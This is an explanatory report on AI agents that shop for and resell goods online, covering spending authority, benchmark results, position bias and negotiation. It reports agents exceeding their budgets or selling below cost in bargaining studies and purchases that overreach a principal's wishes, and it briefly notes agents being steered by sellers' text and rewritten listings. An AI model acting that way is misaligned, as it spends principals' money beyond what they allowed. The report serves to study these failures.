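# AI agents that buy and resell in online marketplaces: how they work, what goes wrong with spending authority, and how they can be overseen

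## A software agent with a budget and a shopping goal

An AI shopping agent is a program that uses a language model to look for goods online and, if its owner allows it, to pay for them. A language model alone only produces text, so the agent connects it to tools, such as a search function or a checkout, and lets it keep using them until it reaches a goal or someone stops it. Economists call the person or firm an agent acts for the principal. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anyone who deploys such a system, whether a consumer or a business.

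Most of these agents buy things that the principal means to keep. The same kind of agent could also buy things to resell, but it would then have to find customers as well as goods. Suppose a principal gives an agent $500 and 30 days to buy used camera lenses on one marketplace (a site where many sellers offer goods to many buyers under the operator's rules) and resell them on another. Buying something where it is cheaper to sell it where it is more expensive is called arbitrage. Currency traders can make both trades at nearly the same moment, but weeks may pass between buying and selling a used lens, and the agent can only guess the resale price until the lens sells.

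### The loop, and two ways into a shop

The software around the model first gives it a block of text containing the goal, the budget, the date, and a list of the tools it may call. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a search for used 50 mm lenses under $120. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then reads the longer text and makes another request. It might open one listing, then look up what similar lenses have sold for on the other marketplace, then ask the seller whether the glass has scratches. One purchase might take dozens of these turns.

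The model only requests payments, and other software makes them, so a spending limit can be enforced outside the model, where the model's mistakes cannot loosen it. However, the model receives both the principal's instructions and a stranger's product description as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

A software agent chooses its own next step, whereas ordinary shopping software leaves that choice to the user. Shahidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with academic research. Someone using Google Scholar refines the queries and does the reasoning, while an agent such as Google's Deep Research decides what to search for next and when it has enough for a report. They argue that people will want an agent for one of two reasons: it may choose better than they would, or it may choose about as well, or even somewhat worse, but save them most of the effort. The second reason fits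 the lens trade, since a program can watch two marketplaces for a month to make $20 on a lens and few people would do that themselves.

The agent can use a shop's web page as a person would, reading the screen or the page's code, clicking buttons and filling in forms. This works in principle on any site, but every click takes a turn of the loop, and a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt the agent. The retailer Walmart considers its own customer website slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

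The alternative is an application programming interface, or API, which lets the agent send structured requests directly to the merchant's computers to check stock, get a price with shipping, or place an order. An API is faster and leaves less to interpretation, but it exists only where the merchant has agreed to build it. A spokesperson told Jones (2025), in *OpenAI launches shopping assistant*, that ChatGPT could not yet check out everywhere because without an integration "the model would be guessing its way through a checkout flow". Several companies are now trying to standardise these connections. OpenAI and the payment firm Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has its own Universal Commerce Protocol.

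Neither route suits the lens agent well. The connected retailers listed in OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), including Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot, sell mainly new goods from stock. A used lens is a single item with its own scratches, and the facts that determine its value may appear only in a photograph or in the seller's reply to a question. Some large marketplaces offer professional sellers an API for listing stock, so the agent's selling may be easier to automate than its buying.

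### Recommend, confirm, or buy alone

How much authority the principal gives an agent is separate from how the agent accesses the marketplace. The agent may only recommend items, leaving the principal to buy them. It may choose an item and add it to the basket but wait for approval before paying. Or it may buy without asking, within limits the principal set beforehand.

Sources divide this scale in slightly different ways. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026) distinguishes assisted shopping, where the user approves each payment, from "semi-agentic" systems that buy once preset conditions are met and autonomous agents that receive only a goal. The difference between a condition and a goal matters because it determines how much of the decision is left to the agent. A price tracker that buys a particular lens when it drops below $100 carries out a decision the user has already made.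 An agent told to "buy lenses that you can resell at a profit" decides which lens to buy, from whom and at what price, and the user may learn of the decision only from the card statement.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) use a finer scale, adapted from older work on levels of automation: recommending, shortlisting, adding to the cart, checking out and purchasing. When they ask people how far an agent may go, they reduce the scale to three answers: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. They also separate the technical ability to pay from permission to make a given purchase. An agent with a working card and $500 of credit can buy a $480 lens from an unrated seller with no right of return. If the principal would not have let it do so without asking, the purchase is overreach, even though no rule or limit stopped it.

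Asking the principal to confirm each purchase is probably a safe middle course for someone buying one pair of shoes, but it works less well for the lens trade. A bargain may go to another buyer while the principal is asleep, and an agent that asks about every listing leaves the principal with much of the work it was meant to save. People may also stop checking each purchase after a while. In an interview reported by The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, the Visa executive Jack Forestell imagined an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after a customer had approved a thousand agent purchases.

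### What $500 and 30 days require

The lens instruction already gives the agent a rough spending authority by specifying what it may buy (used lenses), how much it may spend ($500), whom it may pay (sellers on one marketplace) and until when (30 days). But it leaves open whether an agent that sells a lens for $140 on day 12 may spend that $140 on another. A $500 cap on all payments forbids this once the agent has spent the original $500, while a $500 cap on money at risk at any one time may permit it. A principal who has not considered this leaves the decision to the agent.

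To carry out even this small plan, the agent needs several powers, and each opens the principal to a different kind of harm.

The agent needs an account on each marketplace. If it uses the principal's own accounts, it can see whatever they hold, which may include old messages and saved addresses and cards, and its conduct affects the principal's ratings. A marketplace that objects to automated use may suspend an account the principal has spent years building up. Opening a new account means accepting terms of service, and Sheppard Mullin doubts whether a person is bound when an agent clicks "I agree" on a site the person has never visited.

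The agent needs a way to pay. A raw card number exposes the whole credit line to anyone who can steer the agent or read its records. It is safer to use a payment token, a number that stands in for the card. In ChatGPT's first checkout feature, OpenAI tied each token to a specific amount and merchant. That protects the card but doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong lens. Sheppard Mullin expects fraud to shift accordingly, from stolen cards to stolen or manipulated agents, and warns of purchases that follow every preset rule but don't reflect what the user wanted. The payment industry is working on one answer, digitally signed records of the principal's authority, called mandates.

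The agent also has to write to strangers. When it asks about a scratch or offers $90 for a $110 lens, it may reveal how much it has left to spend, or promise to buy something the principal would have refused. It also has to read the replies, and a dishonest seller can write anything in them.

Unlike a buyer for personal use, the agent also has to write listings. It knows the lens only from the first seller's photographs and description. If it copies "no fungus" into its own listing and the next buyer finds fungus, the principal pays for the refund. The agent also needs a person to open the parcel, inspect the glass, repack the lens and post it.

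The agent also needs a shipping address. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* describes how the agent in OpenAI's newest payment product automatically passes the user's address and contact details to the merchant. Giving a home address to a department store is routine, but the lens agent would repeatedly give it to private individuals, along with evidence that valuable camera equipment arrives there.

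### Suleyman's test

The best-known early version of a money-making agent is a thought experiment about measuring AI, from *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI. Alan Turing's 1950 test was meant to show whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, but Suleyman wanted to know what it could do. Information Age quotes his instruction to the machine, "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", with $100,000 to start from. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) noted that several outlets were covering the proposal about ten weeks before the book was published on 5 September 2023.

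The steps Suleyman had in mind went well beyond shopping. As Fortune (2023) summarised them, the AI would think up an original product, draw up a business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. Suleyman called the ability to do this "artificial capable intelligence", and according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he expected AI to be creating and selling products autonomously within two years. In January 2026, after those two years had passed, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that he still described artificial capable intelligence as the next big milestone to watch for, in a version that required the agent to make the money "legally".

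The lens agent has a budget two hundred times smaller than the one in Suleyman's test and invents nothing. A 10% profit would be a good result for it, while Suleyman asks for a tenfold return. But the lens agent is the more useful case for thinking about control. Suleyman's test is scored on the final balance, so an agent could pass it while spending in ways its backer would have forbidden, and the word "legally" excludes only some of those.

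### What agents could buy by the end of 2026

The consumer products on sale so far are for people buying for their own use. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered checkout to its paying subscribers in 2024 and to all US users in 2025. Parts of the process were makeshift. Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026) reported that merchants saw the charge as coming from a Perplexity employee. Amazon built a "Buy for Me" button that places orders on other brands' websites for customers of its own app. ChatGPT followed in September 2025 with Instant Checkout. CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool* explained that the feature began with US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and handled one item at a time. More than a million merchants on Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, were due to be added next.

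Few merchants joined ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, and in early March 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was turning away from the feature. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* cited Shopify's president as saying that only around a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gave a higher figure from Shopify, about 30, which is still a tiny fraction of its millions of merchants. On 24 March OpenAI wrote that the first version had lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

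Shoppers were also lukewarm. *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (Axios, 2026) reports Walmart's Daniel Danker as saying that the conversion rate (the share of visits ending in a sale) was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent the customer to Walmart's site. Walmart has reasons to prefer customers on its own site, and this was not a controlled experiment. But the figure is consistent with Adobe's measurements for September 2026, reported in IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), which found that visitors sent to US retail sites by AI tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. People who click through from a chatbot may have already decided to buy, so the comparison may overstate the chatbot's effect. Still, the in-chat checkout seems to have been a bigger problem than the recommendations.

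The retreat was partial. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described plans that Visa and OpenAI announced in June, without a launch date, for agents that pay under user-set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presented the product on 13 November. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay without seeing the user's card details, and it is designed to work with businesses' existing payment systems. Unlike Instant Checkout, it doesn't require each merchant to join, but it works only if merchants don't block the agent. At launch, only a limited group of US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use it.

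Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users of the wallet must still approve each purchase with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check, and that Meta's agent Muse works in much the same way. OpenAI plans to let users pre-approve some purchases. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), published on 21 October, announced separate profiles for each agent on a customer's account. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reported that customers will approve every purchase by default but will be able to let an agent spend up to a limit instead, with $50, $100 and $200 as Walmart's examples. Walmart may still ask for confirmation of purchases within the limit. Amazon, by contrast, blocked Muse and took Perplexity to court over its shopping agent.

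This caution roughly matches what consumers say they want. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, which the consulting firm Accenture ran in January 2026. Of these, 74% would let an agent carry out specific tasks, 32% would let it choose a purchase that they then approve, and 9% would let it complete purchases by itself within set boundaries. Even for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, where people were most willing to delegate, only 12.5% would let an agent complete purchases by itself. The tasks behind the 74% figure include returns and complaints as well as reordering, so it does not show how many people would let an agent shop for them.

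Other polls give higher numbers for letting an agent buy: 34% in a survey by the marketing firm Omnisend, and 31% in one by the identity-security company Okta, which asked about purchases without a check. The wording evidently matters a lot, and most respondents had never tried what they were asked about. There is less evidence on behaviour, but it points towards the low end of the poll results. In November 2026 Caila Schwartz of the software company Salesforce put the share of shoppers who had ever used an agent to make a purchase at about 8%, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. That figure does not separate purchases the shopper approved from those the agent made alone. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) recorded a 91% rise over the previous year in traffic from AI tools to US retail sites, but this measures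 people using AI to find things and is weak evidence of whether they or an agent made any purchase.

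## How the agent searches and chooses among offers

Given an instruction such as "buy used lenses you can resell at a profit", the lens agent writes a search query, reads a page of results, opens some of the listings, compares them and picks one to buy. Each step drops some information, which the model then can't consider when it chooses. Nearly all the experiments on these steps used agents that buy for a person's own use, so any lesson for resale is an inference.

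### From a goal to a shortlist

The agent first loses offers when it writes the search query. It can't search for items "likely to sell for more elsewhere", so it has to search for something specific, such as "50 mm lens, used, under $120". That query excludes every other focal length and misses a lens listed as "grandad's old camera thing", which may be the best bargain on the site. A person buying a lens to keep usually has a clearer idea of what they want, but they leave part of it unsaid.

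The results page then shows only some of the matching offers, in an order the marketplace chooses partly for its own profit. Other offers are missing from the comparison because the agent can't open the shops' sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined 555 merchant websites and found that about one in five did not let a declared agent (one that identifies itself as an agent) read the home page. Among merchants that published enough terms for the study to score them, the term most often left unspecified was the total price with everything included. An unexpected $12 for postage might not matter much to a shopper, but it would take more than half the profit on a lens that the agent buys for $100 and hopes to sell for $120.

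Opening a listing uses a turn of the agent's loop, so the agent opens some listings and judges the rest from the results page. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared 7,000 sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people and were less deterred by a low rank. But unlike the human shoppers, they were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page. Wadi and Ma connect this to a known weakness of language models, which often use material in the middle of a long text less well than material at either end.

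Comparing offers is harder still, because the listing's text may omit the facts that should decide the choice. Once the agent has chosen, its reasons for rejecting the other listings are kept only if the surrounding software logs them. The terms of the offer can also be lost. *Get In, Decide, Prove* found that before the purchase, the agent's own record was the only record of the terms the shop had displayed.

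### How often the agent finds the right product

In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) tried to find where these losses occur. The three, who work at the online marketplace company Shopee, wrote 662 shopping tasks, each with about ten customer requirements split among three places. Some are in the opening request, often only as hints. Others are in a stored profile that the agent has to look up, and the agent learns the rest only if it asks the right question. The agent searches a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products and must recommend exactly one within 100 tool calls. It succeeds if it names the intended product or another that meets every requirement.

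Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven models, succeeding in 57.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 47.0%, and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B came last at 19.5%. The scoring is strict, and a recommendation that misses one requirement in ten usually fails. GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements. If its misses were spread at random, it would meet all ten in only about 12% of the tasks, so they evidently cluster, probably because a wrong product tends to fail several requirements at once.

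GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the opening request but only about 70% of those it had to find in the profile or by asking a question. Almost every model read the profile, so the difficulty was in acting on it. Average accuracy across the seven models was also lower when requirements were hinted at, falling from 51.8% for requests with at most one hinted requirement to 27.2% for those with three or more. Adding plainly stated requirements had no comparable effect, so a principal can improve results considerably by stating requirements explicitly.

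GPT-5.4 asked the customer a question in every task, nearly always at the start, but did no better on the hidden requirements than models that asked late and rarely. Opus 4.6, one of those models, searched and checked more, but in about 15% of tasks it never delivered a recommendation.

The agents did worst on requirements that depended on other customers' opinions, such as whether a charger works with the phone lying flat. Du and colleagues examined 376 of these failures in which the agent had still recommended something. In 164, the agent had searched the product's reviews and found no matching text, and in 26 it had not searched them. It had retrieved some review text in the other 186, but when the researchers audited 104 failures with retrieved text, the text contained the evidence the agent needed in only 28. Finding the evidence was a much bigger problem than interpreting it. Evidence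 would probably be even harder to find for a used lens, since there may be no reviews of that particular copy.

Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so 57.1% is probably a low estimate for today's best agents. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including more recent ones, in a simulated market where each model played either a buyer or a merchant. Over 200 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85.6%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 85.0% and the weakest model 65.9%. In another 60 tasks, which required searching 785,022 listings, average scores ranged from 56.1% to 91.4%, with Gemini 3.6 Flash scoring highest.

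These percentages include partial credit, so they overstate how often an agent completed the whole job. According to the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol lost some credit in 63 of the 200 tasks and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 70, so they earned full marks in about 68% and 65% of tasks. Problems with evidence, such as failing to tie a claim about a product to the right record, were again the most common. They accounted for most of the lost credit in 28 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 63 imperfect runs.

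Fan and colleagues also show why looking at what the agent bought isn't enough. Across all ten models, 861 runs in the 200-task set fell short of full credit, and 99 of those left the market in the same state as a full-credit run of the same task. An agent can buy the right grinder without having checked that it was the right one, and someone who looked only at the order wouldn't notice the missing check until the agent bought a wrong one.

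A reselling agent needs the skills tested by both the buyer and merchant tasks in this benchmark. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.8% on merchant tasks and 86.2% on buyer tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash showed a similar gap. This is slight evidence that buying is harder than selling, because there were only 15 merchant tasks and none involved shipping a real parcel or winning over indifferent customers.

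Other tests give quite different numbers. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.1% on shopping in late November 2025. *RealWorldShop* (2026), which tests conversations, reports that a base model succeeded in 51% of cases where the shopper overrode an earlier preference, and the full agent in 75%. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank systems across tests.

### What makes an agent pick one product over another

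A benchmark needs a right answer, but much shopping has none, since eight toothpastes may all be acceptable. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulator called ACES to study why an agent picks one product over the others in such cases. Its mock shop displays eight products in two rows of four, each with a title, a price, a star rating, a number of reviews and sometimes a label. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The software gives the model a screenshot of the page and a deliberately vague request to choose something good for a typical person.

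If agents on a real marketplace often buy the product at the top left, they may be responding to the position, or the marketplace may have put its best product there. To separate these explanations, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each product category, with the products in random places. They also assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" at random, and randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts. Because placement was random, good products were on average no more common in the top row than in the bottom one. If the agent still buys more from the top row, the position must be the cause. The same reasoning applies to the labels, prices and ratings, but not to anything the experiment didn't vary, such as the right to return an item.

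To measure the effects, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. It gives each product j a score U(j), which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

P(j) = exp U(j) / [exp U(1) + exp U(2) + … + exp U(8)]

If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. Putting the published coefficients for GPT-4.1 into the formula gives the top-left product about a 37% chance and the bottom-right one about 4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right to the second or third place in the top row raised its chances about fivefold, while moving it to the top-left corner brought only half that gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row less strongly and chose more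 often from the two right-hand columns. The best position for a seller's product therefore depends on which model the shopping agent uses.

Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much a seller who improved a listing could raise the price without losing sales.

| Improvement to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
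| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Star rating 0.1 higher | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The "Overall Pick" label, the marketplace's own endorsement, would raise the share of times Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a product from 10% to 42.6%. The "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. Advertising may still pay, because the fee usually buys a better position as well. Warnings that stock was running out had little effect or a slightly negative one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a similar contrast in GPT-4o's choice of headphones, where an appeal to authority offset a price difference of 19.8% and a scarcity message offset only 1.6%.

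The agents responded sensibly to price. For a product with a small market share, a 1% price rise cut sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands.

Favouring cheap, well-rated and much-reviewed products is mostly sensible for someone buying toothpaste, but less so for a reseller. A lens that can be resold at a profit is likely to be one that other buyers have overlooked, perhaps because it has a poor title, comes from a new seller or appears far down the page. An agent with the habits ACES measured would favour conspicuous listings, whose prices probably already reflect their appeal.

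### Small savings, new versions and rewritten listings

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a clear right answer. In one, eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the saving in 0.5% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 63.7%. In another, one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked it in 28.7% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Newer versions generally made fewer mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the rating test than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed in only 6.7% of trials.

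Some of the models' explanations for their mistakes suggest that they missed the price difference. In others, the model identified the cheapest product and then bought another, sometimes on the grounds that it preferred the "standard" price. This mistake matters more to a trader than to a household because it reduces the profit on resale. If two equivalent lenses cost $100 and $110 and either would resell for $120, buying the more expensive one halves the profit before fees. Explicit instructions worked much better. The newest models in the study made no errors when told to keep to a budget or buy a given brand, and when told to buy a given colour, the worst of them chose the wrong one in 3.8% of trials.

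The choice of model can affect which product is bought as much as anything the seller does. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, against about 25% for the other two models, and some stapler brands sold nothing. If many resellers ran the same model, they would presumably compete for the same few lenses and bid up prices until the profit was gone. Updates can also shift demand. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top one. A principal who tested an agent before such an update would have to test it again.

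Telling the model to ignore position made little difference. Telling it to prioritise price as well made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. The bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, of the kind an API returns. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The researchers concluded that the bias would have to be addressed in the design of the system. The software could, for example, give the model the same choice several times, shuffling the results each time, and keep the most frequent answer. This would average out the position effect much as the experiment does, but would require extra calls to the model.

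The last ACES experiment tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product description. The researchers recorded 200 choices by the buying agent and picked one product that had sold at least once. They gave a second AI model the product's description and every competitor's market share, and told it to make the description more appealing to the agent without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 shuffled pages with the new description. On average, the product gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

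The effect varied widely by category and model. In three quarters of the combinations, the rewrite had no statistically significant effect, but in the rest it could be very large, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was buying. The product and its price stayed the same, so the agent was reacting only to the wording. The lens agent could use this when it writes its own listings, but as a buyer it is exposed to every seller who does the same.

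Newer models have since replaced all three main models in that study. In a later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that position effects differ between models, that a "Sponsored" label counts against a product, that the marketplace's endorsement helps it greatly, and that a rewritten description can significantly raise its market share. Those models are no longer the newest either, and the numbers in the table above do not measure the behavior of current agents.

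Studies outside ACES also suggest position bias, but its size varies so much that it has to be measured for each agent. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the agent chose the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to about 65% in trials where little else distinguished the options. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that moving a hotel from first to fifth place in a list lowered its chance of a recommendation by only 3.7 percentage points on average. Most models hardly reacted to order, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

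One weakness of ACES is that its shop has no product pages to open, and everything the model can know is on one screen. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have built a tool, ABxLab, to run the same kind of experiment in a more realistic shop. It alters the code of an existing web page before the page reaches the agent. The researchers have tested 17 agents in over 80,000 trials, with human shoppers for comparison.

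### When the sellers answer back

In ACES, the sellers' offers are fixed on a page. On a second-hand marketplace, offers often arrive as messages, one after another, and the agent must decide when to stop waiting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Each customer and each business has an agent. A customer's agent can search for businesses, send them messages, receive formal order proposals and pay. At first it doesn't know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the business agents don't know the customer's budget. The customers and businesses are synthetic. A customer might want a Mexican restaurant with particular dishes and free parking, or a building contractor.

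The researchers judged the market by welfare, meaning how well off the participants end up. A customer gains when the agent finds a business that supplies what was asked for at a good price, and loses out when it settles for a poor match. The gap between total welfare and the best achievable total shows how much value the agents failed to capture. The leading models came close to the best total, but only when the search function worked ideally. Performance fell sharply as the market grew, so more choice did not in itself make customers better off.

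Every model Bansal and colleagues tested tended to accept the first proposal it received, a tendency known as first-proposal bias. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. This bias differs from the position effects in ACES, where the agent could see all eight products at once, because here the agent committed before seeing the other offers.

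Taking the first acceptable offer can be reasonable. Economists who study search have long pointed out that a buyer should stop looking once they expect to lose more by waiting for another offer than they would gain from it. A good used lens, for example, may sell within an hour. But a software agent can read one more message with very little effort, so it should usually be pickier than a person, and these agents seem to have been less picky. The bias toward first offers would also favour professional sellers with automated replies over private individuals who answer after work, though the individuals are probably more likely to offer an underpriced lens. A rule in the surrounding software could help, for instance by holding all proposals until a fixed time and then showing them to the model together.

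Bansal and colleagues also examined whether businesses could manipulate the customers' agents, and report both vulnerabilities and biases. Their paper dates from October 2025, so its figures, like those from ACES, come from an earlier generation of models.

### What the agent's questions give away

The benchmark results above suggest that principals should describe their needs fully, because agents handle unstated needs badly. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) found a drawback to this, since an agent that talks to sellers also gives them information. In the study, a buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. Some buyer agents received a description of their customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable noise cancellation, but no budget. Others received a maximum budget in dollars and strict orders to keep it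 secret. The study covered six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, with 60 conversations at each level for each type of instruction, or 720 in all.

A separate model then read each conversation, without seeing the product catalogue, and estimated the most the customer would pay. For described customers, the estimate rose by an average of $100 for every extra $100 the customer was willing to pay, though individual estimates were still off by $48 on average. For customers with secret budgets, the estimate rose by only $21 for every extra $100, and the average error was $92.

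The agents that were given only a description of the customer had not disobeyed any instruction, since they had no budget figure to hide. An agent shopping for an audio enthusiast asks about sound quality, while one shopping for a student hesitates over a $40 difference, and a seller can infer a budget from either. When Alavi and Nozari deleted every mention of occupation, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the budget estimates still rose by $93 for each extra $100. They argue that no instruction to the agent can prevent this, because shopping well for a customer reveals what the customer can afford. The defences they suggest, such as an intermediary that makes the customer anonymous, all give up some personalisation.

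A seller who knows what a buyer would pay can set the price accordingly. How much more the buyer ends up paying depends on the bargaining and on whether other sellers offer the same thing, so the slope measures the buyer's exposure to a higher price, not the actual loss. The lens agent can avoid some of this exposure because it decides using a resale estimate and a maximum price for each lens, so it doesn't need to pose as a keen photographer with a good salary. The experiment suggests that an agent given a private number of this kind reveals less than one given a description of the customer, though even the number left some trace in the conversation.

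## How agents bargain with each other

Asking prices on second-hand marketplaces are often negotiable. To negotiate, an agent needs a reservation price, which is the most it will pay when buying or the least it will accept when selling. It also needs a budget that it does not disclose and a rule for when to stop bargaining.

The budget and the reservation price are easy to confuse. The lens agent has $500 to spend, but if it expects to resell a particular lens for $120 and wants a profit after postage and fees, it should perhaps pay no more than $100. An agent that compares offers only with its budget might pay $150 for the same lens.

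Suppose an agent can spend up to $100 on a lens, and the seller asks $110 but would privately accept $80. Any price between $80 and $100 is better for both sides than no deal. The agent offers $70, the seller comes down to $100, the agent goes up to $80, and they split the difference at $90. Now suppose the seller begins by asking how much the buyer can spend, and the agent truthfully answers $100. The seller has no reason to go lower and offers the lens for $100. The agent accepts because the price is within its limit, so its answer costs the principal $10.

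An agent can also stop bargaining too early or too late. If it accepts any price within its limit, it misses discounts that one more message might have won, much like the agents with first-proposal bias that Bansal and colleagues observed. If it never gives up, it may keep haggling with a seller whose minimum is higher than the agent's maximum.

### Breaking limits and failing to walk away

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could, to refuse anything above its budget, and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller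 was told to make as much profit as possible without going below cost. A negotiation counted as a failure if the two had not agreed after 30 rounds.

Each pair bargained over each product five times, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal is possible unless one side breaks its limit, so the agents should walk away, but some didn't. Across all budgets, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did each about 6% of the time, while six of the nine models stayed below 3% on both measures. Even 3% is high for a mistake that ordinary software could prevent by checking the price against the agent's limit before the agent accepts.

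No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, but several models paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked what the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer agreed, although it had known the retail price from the start.

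Buyers with larger budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. Average discounts shrank as budgets grew, and differed by almost nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, since a buyer with little money can only close a deal at a large discount. Still, it is a reason to give a bargaining agent a maximum price for each item and keep the total budget out of its instructions. Weak buyers with small budgets instead kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out.

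The models also differed widely in how well they bargained. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini made the most on each completed sale but closed too few sales to earn the highest total profit. The choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was selling.

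Zhu and colleagues measured this inequality in money by replacing DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, with a weaker model on one side. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less for the same goods, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. These figures come from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages probably reflect the houses much more than the electronics. All nine models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

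A newer test suggests that the better models now rarely accept bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between companies, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost them money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for mid-range and top models. A reseller who earns a few dollars per item may be tempted to use a cheap model, and would then need a separate check that each deal is profitable.

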